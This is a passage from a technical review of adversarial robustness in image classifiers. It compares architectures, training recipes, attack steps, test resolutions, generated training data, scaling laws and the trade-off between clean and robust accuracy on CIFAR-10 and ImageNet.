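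Starting from pre-trained weights also seems mainly to save training time. Liu and colleagues trained a Swin-B to 57.3% robust accuracy from random weights and to 57.4% from a model pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million pictures in 21,000 classes. The pre-trained model got close to its final robustness much sooner, by about epoch 100. Singh and colleagues also found no further benefit from ImageNet-21K. The large gains from pre-training in their table come from runs of only 50 epochs, in which a randomly initialised network has little time to catch up.

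Starting from pretrained weights can give worse results than starting from random ones. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a ViT-B image encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. It reached 42.8%, compared with 49.7% from random weights. They suspect that the encoder had to be largely rebuilt during training because it had been separated from the text half of CLIP.

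### Is one architecture more robust than another?

Singh and colleagues collected results for many robust models on the leaderboard's 5,000 images. In the table below, "ARES" means Liu and colleagues' recipe, "warm start" means Singh and colleagues' recipe, and "other" covers models from several other groups. XCiT is a transformer that applies attention between feature channels instead of between patches. All images are 224 × 224 pixels, and the attack is AutoAttack at 4/255.

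| Model | Recipe | Weights (millions) | Epochs | Attack steps | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | other | 25.0 | 100 | 1 | 67.44 | 35.54 |
| ViT-S | other | 22.1 | 100 | 1 | 66.62 | 36.56 |
| XCiT-S12 | other | 26.0 | 110 | 1 | 72.34 | 41.78 |
| ViT-S | warm start | 22.1 | 300 | 2 | 69.22 | 44.04 |
| ConvNeXt-T | other | 28.6 | 110 | 1 | 71.60 | 44.40 |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | warm start | 22.8 | 300 | 2 | 72.56 | 48.08 |
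| ConvNeXt-T | warm start | 28.6 | 300 | 2 | 72.40 | 48.60 |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | warm start | 28.6 | 300 | 2 | 72.72 | 49.46 |
| ViT-B | other | 86.6 | 90 | 3 | 70.42 | 43.02 |
| XCiT-L12 | other | 104.0 | 110 | 1 | 73.76 | 47.60 |
| Swin-B | other | 87.7 | 90 | 3 | 74.76 | 48.10 |
| ViT-B | other | 86.6 | 300 | 2 | 76.62 | 53.50 |
| ViT-B + ConvStem | warm start | 87.1 | 250 | 2 | 76.30 | 54.66 |
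| ConvNeXt-B | ARES | 88.6 | 300 | 3 | 76.02 | 55.82 |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | warm start | 88.8 | 250 | 2 | 75.90 | 56.14 |
| Swin-B | ARES | 87.7 | 300 | 3 | 76.16 | 56.16 |

A different recipe often changes the score more than a different architecture does. Swin-B scored 8.1 points higher with the ARES recipe than with a 90-epoch recipe, and the two ViT-B entries with a patch stem are 10.5 points apart. Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, which share the ARES recipe and are almost the same size, differ by only 0.34 points, or 17 images. The warm-start ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem scored one image lower than the ARES Swin-B, although it used a different recipe and fewer attack steps.

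Comparisons that match recipe and size support this. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which ResNets and vision transformers of similar size were about equally robust once the ResNet had a smoother activation function. That study's two models are in the first two rows of the table and differ by one point. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, ConvNeXt-T beat ViT-S by 4.6 points when both had patch stems, but by only 1.4 when both had a ConvStem. Much of the apparent weakness of attention therefore came from the large separate patches that ViT starts from.

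The ARES training recipe probably suits Swin and ConvNeXt better than ViT, so the ARES results probably overstate how much weaker ViT is. With that recipe, ViT-B scored 49.7% on Liu and colleagues' 1,000 pictures, while the similarly sized Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B scored 57.3% and 56.8%. Other recipes have taken ViT-B to 53.50% with a patch stem and 54.66% with a ConvStem.

Swin may still have a small advantage over ConvNeXt. Liu and colleagues trained both at three sizes, and Swin led by 1.3 points among the small models, 0.5 among the medium and 2.2 among the large. The large models are nearly equal in size, with 196.5 million weights for Swin-L and 197.8 million for ConvNeXt-L. The leads amount to between five and 22 pictures, and each comparison rests on one model of each kind, so retraining could change them. Liu and colleagues attribute Swin's success to its combination of attention and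 stage-by-stage shrinking, which they think helps training focus on the overall layout of a picture. But ConvNeXt comes very close without attention, so attention can explain at most a small part of the result.

The high scores of both families seem unlikely to come from misleading gradients. Liu and colleagues also attacked their models with transferred adversarial examples, which need no gradients from the target. As in the white-box tests, Swin was the most robust transformer and ConvNeXt the most robust convolutional network.

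It is harder to say which parts of these networks help. Liu and colleagues believe the patch stem, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers matter most, but they did not test these separately. Peng and colleagues did, training more than 150 models. They changed one part of a ResNet-50 at a time and kept the network at about 26 million weights. For quick comparisons they used Wong and colleagues' one-step training and a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255, under which the unmodified ResNet-50 scored 30.43%.

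| Change to ResNet-50 | Clean (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.09 | 30.43 |
| Filters 7 pixels wide inside the blocks | 59.70 | 34.67 |
| Smoother activation function (SiLU) | 58.19 | 34.07 |
| More layers, mostly in the third of four stages | 57.35 | 33.33 |
| Shrinking moved from the stem to the first stage | 57.08 | 33.08 |
| No normalisation at the start of each block | 56.18 | 31.61 |

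These results match those of Liu and colleagues on larger filters and fewer normalisation layers, but not on activation layers, since removing some made the network less robust. A patch stem was slightly better than the original ResNet stem, but a wider stem with overlapping 7 × 7 windows was better still. Peng and colleagues also found that the inverted bottleneck, a block that widens in the middle, reduces robustness. ConvNeXt is built from such blocks, so its robustness comes from other features or from its training.

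The gains from different design changes do not simply add up. Three changes to layer widths each raised robust accuracy on their own, to between 31.26% and 32.09%, but together they gave only 31.04%. Some design findings may also depend on the training method. When Peng and colleagues gave their ResNet a stem with windows 3 or 5 pixels wide, one-step training collapsed and left the model with no robustness. Singh and colleagues' ConvStem also has 3-pixel windows, but it caused no such problem with two-step training.

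With full three-step training, Peng and colleagues' best small design reached 44.12% on the leaderboard's images. Another group trained a ConvNeXt-T for the same 110 epochs with a one-step attack, and it scored 44.40%. A carefully redesigned ResNet can therefore come close to ConvNeXt, and its components matter more than its family. It is less clear how well an unmodified ResNet would do with the best current training recipe. Liu and colleagues did not study their training techniques on ResNets, because they considered some of them unsuitable for older networks, and they trained their own ResNets on the shorter schedule.

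### The number of attack steps

Some of the older models in the comparison were trained with a one-step attack, which might explain their lower scores. Singh and colleagues tested this on a ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem, using the warm start, heavy augmentation and 50 epochs. Robust accuracy was 46.4% with one-step training and 47.5% with two-step training, while clean accuracy was 71.0% and 69.1%. The one-step model's robust accuracy had not collapsed, and it was still higher than the 44.40% of the earlier ConvNeXt-T, which was trained with one step for 110 epochs. The stronger two-step attack therefore explains only a small part of the improvement.

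A third step raised robust accuracy even less. After 300 epochs, ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem reached 49.46% with two steps and 50.16% with three. After 250 epochs, ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem reached 56.14% with two steps and 56.28% with three, a gain of seven images, while its clean accuracy fell from 75.90% to 75.18%. The third step also increases the computation for each update by a third. Singh and colleagues recommend two steps as a compromise.

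The two recipes differ more in total training compute. The ARES ConvNeXt-B needed the equivalent of 1,200 epochs of ordinary training. The warm-start version took 250 epochs at three gradient passes per update, equivalent to 750 ordinary epochs, and scored 0.3 points higher. The 750 excludes the ordinary training that produced the starting model, though that training needs only one pass per update. The reduction in compute is clearest for anyone who can download that model. Together, Singh and colleagues' experiments still took about 20,000 GPU-hours on A100s.

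### Testing at a higher resolution

Developers can also raise robust accuracy without further training by giving the network larger pictures. Singh and colleagues' models had trained only on pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, but all of them were most robust at 256 × 256 or 288 × 288. For ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Limit on the attack | 192 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
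|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

This is surprising because a larger picture gives the attacker more colour values to change. A 256 × 256 picture has 196,608 of them, 31% more than a 224 × 224 picture, and the attacker may change each by up to ε. According to Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, the additional values should make the attack stronger.

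The gain in clean accuracy offsets this. At 224 pixels, 73.9% of correctly classified pictures survive the attack at 4/255, and at 256 pixels 74.5% do. If that share had stayed at 73.9%, the higher clean accuracy would still have raised robust accuracy by about 0.7 points, more than half of the actual 1.2. At 8/255 the attacker's advantage grows faster. The share that survives is 40% at both 224 and 256 pixels but falls to 36% at 320, where the model is less robust than at its training resolution.

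The small ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem gained a similar 1.3 points at 288 pixels, but ViT-S with a patch stem gained only 0.2 points at its best resolution. A score at 256 or 288 pixels is therefore not comparable with another model's score at 224. ConvNeXt-B's 57.3% is 1.1 points above the ARES Swin-B's score, but that lead comes entirely from the larger images.

### The top of the leaderboard

Liu and colleagues' models and their descendants have held many of the top places on the ImageNet leaderboard. Reznik and colleagues looked at its 24 highest-ranked ℓ∞ models in February 2025. Four were the base and large versions of Swin and ConvNeXt from ARES, and three more started from the weights of Swin-L or ConvNeXt-L.

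Swin-L's 59.56% was the record until June 2024, when MeanSparse reached 59.64%. MeanSparse adds an operation between the layers of an already trained robust model. The operation replaces any internal value that is close to its average over the training images with that average. Small variations around the average contribute little to clean accuracy but can carry an adversarial change from layer to layer, so removing them should weaken attacks more than it reduces clean accuracy.

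The improvement over Swin-L is 0.08 points, or four pictures out of 5,000. AutoAttack's measurement of MeanSparse is also doubtful. Where the operation replaces values with the average, small changes to its input don't affect its output, so the gradient is zero. Attacks that follow gradients then have less information to work with, much as they do when confidence is inflated. An adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence, can get around this with a technique called BPDA. It runs the network normally in the forward direction, but computes gradients using a similar operation whose gradient is useful in place of the flat one.

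RobustBench lists the results of such attacks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as each model's lowest known robust accuracy. The table shows these accuracies in per cent, next to the scores of the same networks without MeanSparse.

| Dataset | Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

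On both datasets, an apparent gain of about two points became a small loss, and RobustBench ranks the MeanSparse models below the networks they build on. The apparent gain on ImageNet was much smaller. If an adaptive attack fooled the MeanSparse version of Swin-L on five more of the 5,000 pictures, that version would score below the original.

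## What more data, compute and larger models add

The Swin and ConvNeXt recipes improved robustness using a fixed set of training images. Researchers have improved it further by adding images, often generated by another network, and by training larger networks on them for longer. These gains are consistent with an argument from learning theory that robust classifiers need more training examples than ordinary ones.

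### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a very simple Gaussian model with two classes, +1 and −1. An example from class +1 is a fixed list θ of d numbers with independent random noise added to each, and an example from class −1 is −θ with noise added. The numbers in θ have a typical size of 1. The noise has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^¼, so when d is large the noise is much larger than any single number in θ. The learning algorithm is given labelled examples but not θ.

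One example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The learner can use the example itself as the classifier's weights, with the signs reversed if it came from class −1. If d = 10,000 and σ = 5, a new example from class +1 scores about 10,000 on average, because many small agreements with the weights add up. Noise typically moves the score by only about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right.

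However, the noise in the weights helps an attacker. The weights have an average magnitude of about 4.1, so an attacker who moves every number in the input by 0.25 can shift the score by 0.25 × 10,000 × 4.1, or about 10,200, which is enough to cancel it. If the learner averages 25 examples, the noise in the weights falls to 1 and their average magnitude falls to about 1.2, so the same attack shifts the score by only about 2,900.

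In general, this averaging method needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, again up to a constant, every method does little better than guessing under attack. With so few examples, the best estimate of θ has small entries, because the noise leaves each of them uncertain. An attacker can subtract this estimate from new examples of class +1 and add it to those of class −1. Nobody who has seen only the training examples can then tell the classes apart. More examples make the entries larger, until the attacker can no longer cancel them within the limit ε.

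For a CIFAR-10 picture √d is about 55, and for a 224 × 224 picture it is 388. These figures can't be used to estimate how many more photographs a real classifier needs, because the theorem does not specify the constants and photographs are not Gaussian. The need for extra examples also depends on the data. In a second model, every number is either +1 or −1, and rounding to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough again. A similar step helped on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

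Experiments with real pictures also suggest that robust training needs more data. PGD training on CIFAR-10 fitted the 50,000 training pictures even under attack, but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test pictures. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 house-number photographs, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training pictures than robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

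### Generated training pictures

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) enlarged CIFAR-10 with images from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. They generated each image for a chosen class, so every image came with a label. In their largest runs, they trained with TRADES on batches of 20% real and 80% generated images.

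They trained the same WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers, ten times the standard width) for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images to see how the number affects accuracy. Accuracies are in per cent, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Generated pictures | Clean, end of training | Robust, best epoch | Robust, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.59 | 54.37 | 45.29 |
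| 100,000 | 87.47 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 89.48 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 90.58 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 90.89 | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 50 million | 91.15 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

With 500,000 generated images, robust overfitting disappears and early stopping no longer matters. Beyond that, robust accuracy rises slowly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity. Short training also limits the gain. An epoch is always 50,000 images, so 400 epochs use only 20 million, and most of the largest pool goes unused. When they trained the same network for 2,400 epochs with 20 million generated images, its robust accuracy reached 67.31%. A WideResNet-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images reached 70.69%, with 93.25% clean accuracy.

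The quality of the generated pictures also matters. It is usually measured by FID, which is lower when the statistics of generated and real pictures are more alike. With one million generated pictures, cutting FID from 35.5 to 2.5 raised robust accuracy from 57.78% to 62.81%, and a further cut to 1.8 raised accuracy to 63.35%. The previous best WideResNet-70-16 trained without outside photographs scored 66.11%. It used 100 million pictures from an older diffusion model, twice as many as the model that beat it.

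The diffusion model had learned from the same 50,000 photographs, so its pictures add no new information about the classes. The lower bound in the Gaussian model applies to every procedure that starts from the original examples, including training a generator and then a classifier. If a similar bound had limited robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 47%, generated pictures could not have helped. The 50,000 photographs must therefore have contained enough information for much higher robust accuracy, which earlier training had failed to extract.

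### A scaling law for robust accuracy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far this approach can go. They trained WideResNets of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, then fitted a formula to the loss on test pictures:

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E,

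where N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures, nearly all of them seen only once. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E remains however large both become. Picture quality enters through B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16, so worse pictures raise the loss that no amount of data can remove. A straight-line fit, 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, converts the loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack.

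Their largest run was a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million weights. It processed 500 million generated pictures, 300 million of them unique. With the best generator's FID of 1.65, the three terms come to 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, and the predicted accuracy is 73.7%. The network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean pictures. The match is partly luck, because accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about a point lower than under this PGD test, and the run also mixed in real pictures.

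About four fifths of the predicted loss comes from the term E, which neither a larger network nor more pictures can reduce. According to the formula, ten times the compute, split evenly between network size and data, would add about 2.4 points of accuracy. Perfect pictures, with an FID of 0, would add about 4.3 points without any extra training compute.

The formula also shows how to divide compute between network size and the number of training pictures. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, and with good pictures N and D should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 was too large for the number of pictures it was trained on. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more pictures, and it scored 71.59%, 0.9 points higher.

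Even with unlimited perfect pictures, predicted accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs. That is roughly 700 million times the compute of their largest run, so the forecast goes far beyond the data behind it. Another version of their formula, which treats picture quality differently, puts the lowest possible loss at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which the same conversion turns into an accuracy ceiling of about 87%. Whatever the exact ceiling, the general conclusion is that scaling this recipe brings slow and shrinking gains.

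### Pictures that people also misread

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked pictures no longer showed the labelled object. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the altered pictures. The people were right on about 64% of them, around 25 percentage points less than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have correctly labelled every picture the model got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%.

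The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the model, because the attack had added features of another animal, such as a bird or a deer. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

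The human estimate of 90% agrees closely with the ceiling from the formula, but this is weak support for either figure. The three colleagues who judged the pictures are a very small sample, and they misread about 11% of the 2,629 pictures before any attack, which accounts for about three of the 9.5 points they lost. The attack was aimed at one model, and a different model would misread a different set of pictures. The study does show that a radius of 8/255 on 32 × 32 pictures can change what a person sees, so perfect robust accuracy is not a sensible target there. Bartoldson and colleagues leave open how much this affects other benchmarks.

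### Vision transformers overtake WideResNets

The formula describes WideResNets, and another architecture may do better. Vision transformers had lagged on small datasets, where they tend to overfit. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers on the 50 million pictures that Wang and colleagues had generated. These transformers cut each picture into patches of only 2 × 2 pixels.

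These vision transformers depend heavily on the generated pictures. After 1,000 epochs of training, a ViT-B/2 scored 56.85% under 40-step PGD with real pictures alone and 73.77% with nine generated pictures for every real one. After 2,000 epochs with the generated pictures, it reached 71.31% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the WideResNet-70-16, which has three times as many weights. Part of this small lead came from tuning, since the transformer scored 71.07% with the WideResNet's settings for label smoothing and for the weight that TRADES puts on robustness.

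Wu and colleagues got the best result by training a ViT-L/2, with 302 million weights, for 10,000 epochs. It reached 74.97% robust accuracy (74.94% in the paper's detailed results) and 95.76% clean accuracy. It processed 500 million images during training, as many as Bartoldson and colleagues' record model, but from a smaller pool of slightly lower quality. For a WideResNet with the same number of weights, the formula predicts about 73% under PGD, or 72% under AutoAttack. The transformer therefore beat the WideResNet trend by about three points, but it is still far below the predicted ceiling.

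The public leaderboard, RobustBench, does not include this result. In April 2026, it still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model first on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and had no entries from 2025 or 2026. The transformer's lead of about 1.3 points is based on Wu and colleagues' own AutoAttack run.

### Scaling up on ImageNet

The largest gain on ImageNet came from AdvXL, a training method that Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They increased both the size of the network and the amount of data. Their largest network, ViT-g/14, has about a billion weights, around five times as many as Swin-L. They trained it on ImageNet and on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion pictures from the web.

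Training at this scale was feasible because most of the pictures were small. The network processed 5.12 billion pictures at 84 × 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 × 224 and 6.4 million at 336 × 336. ViT-g/14 cuts a picture into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so an 84 × 84 picture has 36 patches and takes roughly a seventh of the computation of a 224 × 224 picture, which has 256. The attack also used only two or three steps per picture, which further reduced the computation.

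ViT-g/14 reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports a gain of 11.4 points over the previous ℓ∞ record. The higher final resolution can explain only a little of this, since testing on larger images added just over a point to Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B. The effects of network size and data are harder to separate. The smaller ViT-H/14, trained on the same images, had the same clean accuracy and 69.8% robust accuracy, so the last increase in size added 1.2 points of robust accuracy. Most of the gain must come from the data, the longer training or the earlier increases in size.

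There seem to be no published results from 2025 or 2026 for a larger adversarial training run on ImageNet. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data cut the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, while a model ten times larger cut it by 13.4%. But these attacks were random noise, masks, weather-like corruptions and similar changes, which are much weaker than attacks that search for the worst-case change, so the figures are weak evidence about how adversarial training scales.

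More recent work also uses diffusion models for more than generating extra images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features and reports consistent improvements across datasets. This could matter if, as the CIFAR-10 results suggest, adversarial training doesn't extract all the information in existing photographs.

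### The gap between clean and robust accuracy

More data, more compute and larger models have together raised both clean and robust accuracy, and have usually raised robust accuracy more. The table gives both accuracies in per cent and the gap between them in percentage points. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and model | Extra training pictures | Clean | Robust | Gap |
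|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | none | 85.29 | 57.20 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (2021) | 100 million, older generator | 88.74 | 66.11 | 22.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 50 million, better generator | 93.25 | 70.69 | 22.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L/2 (2025) | 50 million | 95.76 | 74.97 | 20.8 |
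| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (2020) | none | 64.02 | 34.96 | 29.1 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B (2023) | none | 76.16 | 56.16 | 20.0 |
| ImageNet, ViT-g/14 (2024) | over a billion from the web | 83.9 | 71.0 | 12.9 |

The three WideResNet-70-16 rows show that the gap between clean and robust accuracy does not always shrink. The first generated pictures narrowed it by 5.5 points, but the better generator raised both accuracies by about 4.5 points and left the gap unchanged. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap grew from 32.6 to 38.4 points because most of the improvement was in clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 scored 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust there, while Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2, trained three times as long, scored 82.45% and 44.07%.

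Some of the narrowing of the gap between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also unavoidable, because clean accuracy above 93% has little room to rise. This limit matters less on ImageNet, where AdvXL's ViT-g/14 had clean accuracy 7.7 points higher than Swin-B's and robust accuracy 14.8 points higher. Swin-B still correctly classifies 74% of the pictures it gets right once they are attacked, compared with 85% for ViT-g/14.

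## The loss of clean accuracy, its causes and its remedies

Even with more data and larger networks, adversarially trained classifiers remain less accurate on ordinary images than undefended ones. For Swin and ConvNeXt on ImageNet, the difference is about six percentage points. Theorists disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable, but several methods can recover part of the lost accuracy.

### How large the loss is

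*Instruct2Attack* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested undefended and adversarially trained versions of the same networks on RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet images. The robust ResNets come from Salman and colleagues, and the other robust models come from ARES. Accuracies are in per cent and losses in percentage points.

| Model | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.68 | 52.92 | 16.8 |
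| ResNet-50 | 76.52 | 64.02 | 12.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.36 | 76.02 | 7.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.62 | 78.02 | 5.6 |
| Swin-B | 81.98 | 76.16 | 5.8 |
| Swin-L | 85.06 | 78.92 | 6.1 |

*Instruct2Attack* suggests that this loss is also why undefended models do slightly better against its own attack, which edits pictures according to text prompts.

Comparing adversarially trained models with ordinary models that had trained on extra images would overstate the loss of clean accuracy. Developers often pre-train Swin and ConvNeXt on ImageNet-21K, which raises clean accuracy. In ARES-Bench, Liu and colleagues list ordinary models with and without this pre-training and test them on all 50,000 validation images.

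| Model | Ordinary, ImageNet only | Ordinary, ImageNet-21K first | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3 | 86.6 | 78.1 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 | 85.1 | 76.8 |
| Swin-L | not included | 86.3 | 78.7 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 | 84.6 | 73.4 |

The undefended ConvNeXt-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-B in *Instruct2Attack* score slightly below the ImageNet-only versions here and well below the pre-trained ones, so they were probably trained without extra data. The robust models' clean accuracy is 6.2 to 6.7 points lower than that of the ImageNet-only versions.

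The undefended Swin-L was probably pre-trained on extra data. In *Instruct2Attack* it leads Swin-B by 3.1 points, close to the 2.9-point lead that the pre-trained Swin-L has here over the ImageNet-only Swin-B. Pre-training adds about two points to the other three models, so without it the loss for Swin-L would be closer to four points than six. The robust Swin-L may have benefited from the same pictures, since Liu and colleagues mention starting larger robust networks from ImageNet-21K models. But pre-training seems to help robust models less. It raised the clean accuracy of a robust Swin-B by only 0.9 points on a sample of 1,000 pictures.

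The quality of the ordinary model used for comparison matters even more for ViT-B. The robust ViT-B has a clean accuracy 2.4 points lower than that of a ViT-B given ordinary training from random weights, but such training suits ViT badly. A ViT-B that first learned, without labels, to fill in hidden parts of pictures reached 83.6%, which is 10.2 points higher than the same robust model.

### A larger training radius costs more

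Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-28-10, at five ℓ∞ radii. The last three columns give its percentage accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training radius | Clean | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.37 | 25.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 94.67 | 85.66 | 44.23 | 7.42 |
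| 2/255 | 93.22 | 85.56 | 57.17 | 19.96 |
| 4/255 | 90.91 | 84.95 | 63.09 | 31.49 |
| 8/255 | 86.40 | 80.94 | 60.88 | 37.51 |

Training against very small changes to an image, of at most 1/255, lowers clean accuracy by only 0.7 points and raises accuracy under attack at that radius by 60 points. Raising the training radius from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4.5 points and improves accuracy against the strongest attack by only six points. It also makes the network less accurate under weaker attacks, so a developer who expects changes of at most 4/255 has no reason to train at 8/255.

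The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is worse on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem at a radius of 4/255, then for another 25 epochs at 8/255. On 5,000 test images, the extra training lowered clean accuracy from 75.9% to 71.7% and raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 30.4% to 33.2%. The smaller ConvNeXt-T lost about as much clean accuracy, falling from 72.7% to 68.6%.

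### Why robustness might cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that a loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable even with unlimited data. In their model, each example has a label of +1 or −1, one reliable feature and many weak ones. The reliable feature matches the label, say, 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is the label multiplied by a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

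If η = 0.03, a single weak feature gives the right label about 51% of the time. But the sum of 10,000 such features averages 300 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may move each feature by 0.06 can shift the average of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The sign of the sum is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same attack hardly changes the reliable feature. A classifier that uses this feature alone is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack, but its clean accuracy is almost five points lower than that of a classifier that uses the sum.

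No classifier can avoid the conflict. Suppose one has 99% clean accuracy, so it is wrong on 1% of all examples. The reliable feature is misleading in 5% of examples, so the classifier can be wrong on at most a fifth of these and must follow the weak features in the rest. Now suppose an attacker reverses the weak features in the 95% of examples where the reliable feature is correct. Each altered example looks exactly like an unaltered example of the other class whose reliable feature is misleading. The classifier therefore follows the weak features at least four times out of five, and gives the wrong label. It correctly labels at most a fifth of the altered examples, which is 19% of all examples.

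Examples whose reliable feature is misleading from the start do not loosen this limit. In general, if the reliable feature is right with probability p, a clean accuracy of 1 − δ allows a robust accuracy of at most

δ × p / (1 − p).

Real networks show signs of a similar conflict. Liu and colleagues removed fine detail from pictures and measured how much of it each network needed to recognise them. On their scale, the ordinary Swin-B needed detail up to 28.1 on average and the robust one only up to 21.6. Fine detail is easy for an attacker to change but often helps to tell similar classes apart. The robust ConvNeXt-B did better than the ordinary one on sketches (43.6% against 38.2%) but much worse on a set of difficult natural photographs (12.2% against 36.6%). These results fit the idea that robust networks give up useful but fragile features, though they don't show that robust networks have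 to do so.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict. They found that pictures from different classes lie much further apart than the usual attack radius. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 0.21, or about 54 steps on the 255-step scale, in at least one colour value. An attack at 8/255 leaves a picture within 8 steps of its original and at least 46 steps from every picture of another class. A classifier that knew where all the pictures lay could therefore label every attacked picture correctly by giving it the label of the nearest one. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from training methods, which either do not make the network's output change slowly enough around each picture or do not generalise well enough to new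 pictures.

This measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the examples in Tsipras and colleagues' model would also pass the test, even though the loss of accuracy in that model is unavoidable. With 10,000 noisy features, two random examples almost always differ greatly in at least one. Among 60,000 examples, the closest pair from different classes would typically be more than 4 apart, while an attack needs to move each feature by only 0.06. We cannot tell from the distances between the pictures in a dataset whether other, equally likely pictures lie between them.

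Human vision is better evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, because people can usually still recognise an ImageNet photograph after a change of 4/255. This evidence is weaker for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues' human raters misclassified some of the attacked pictures.

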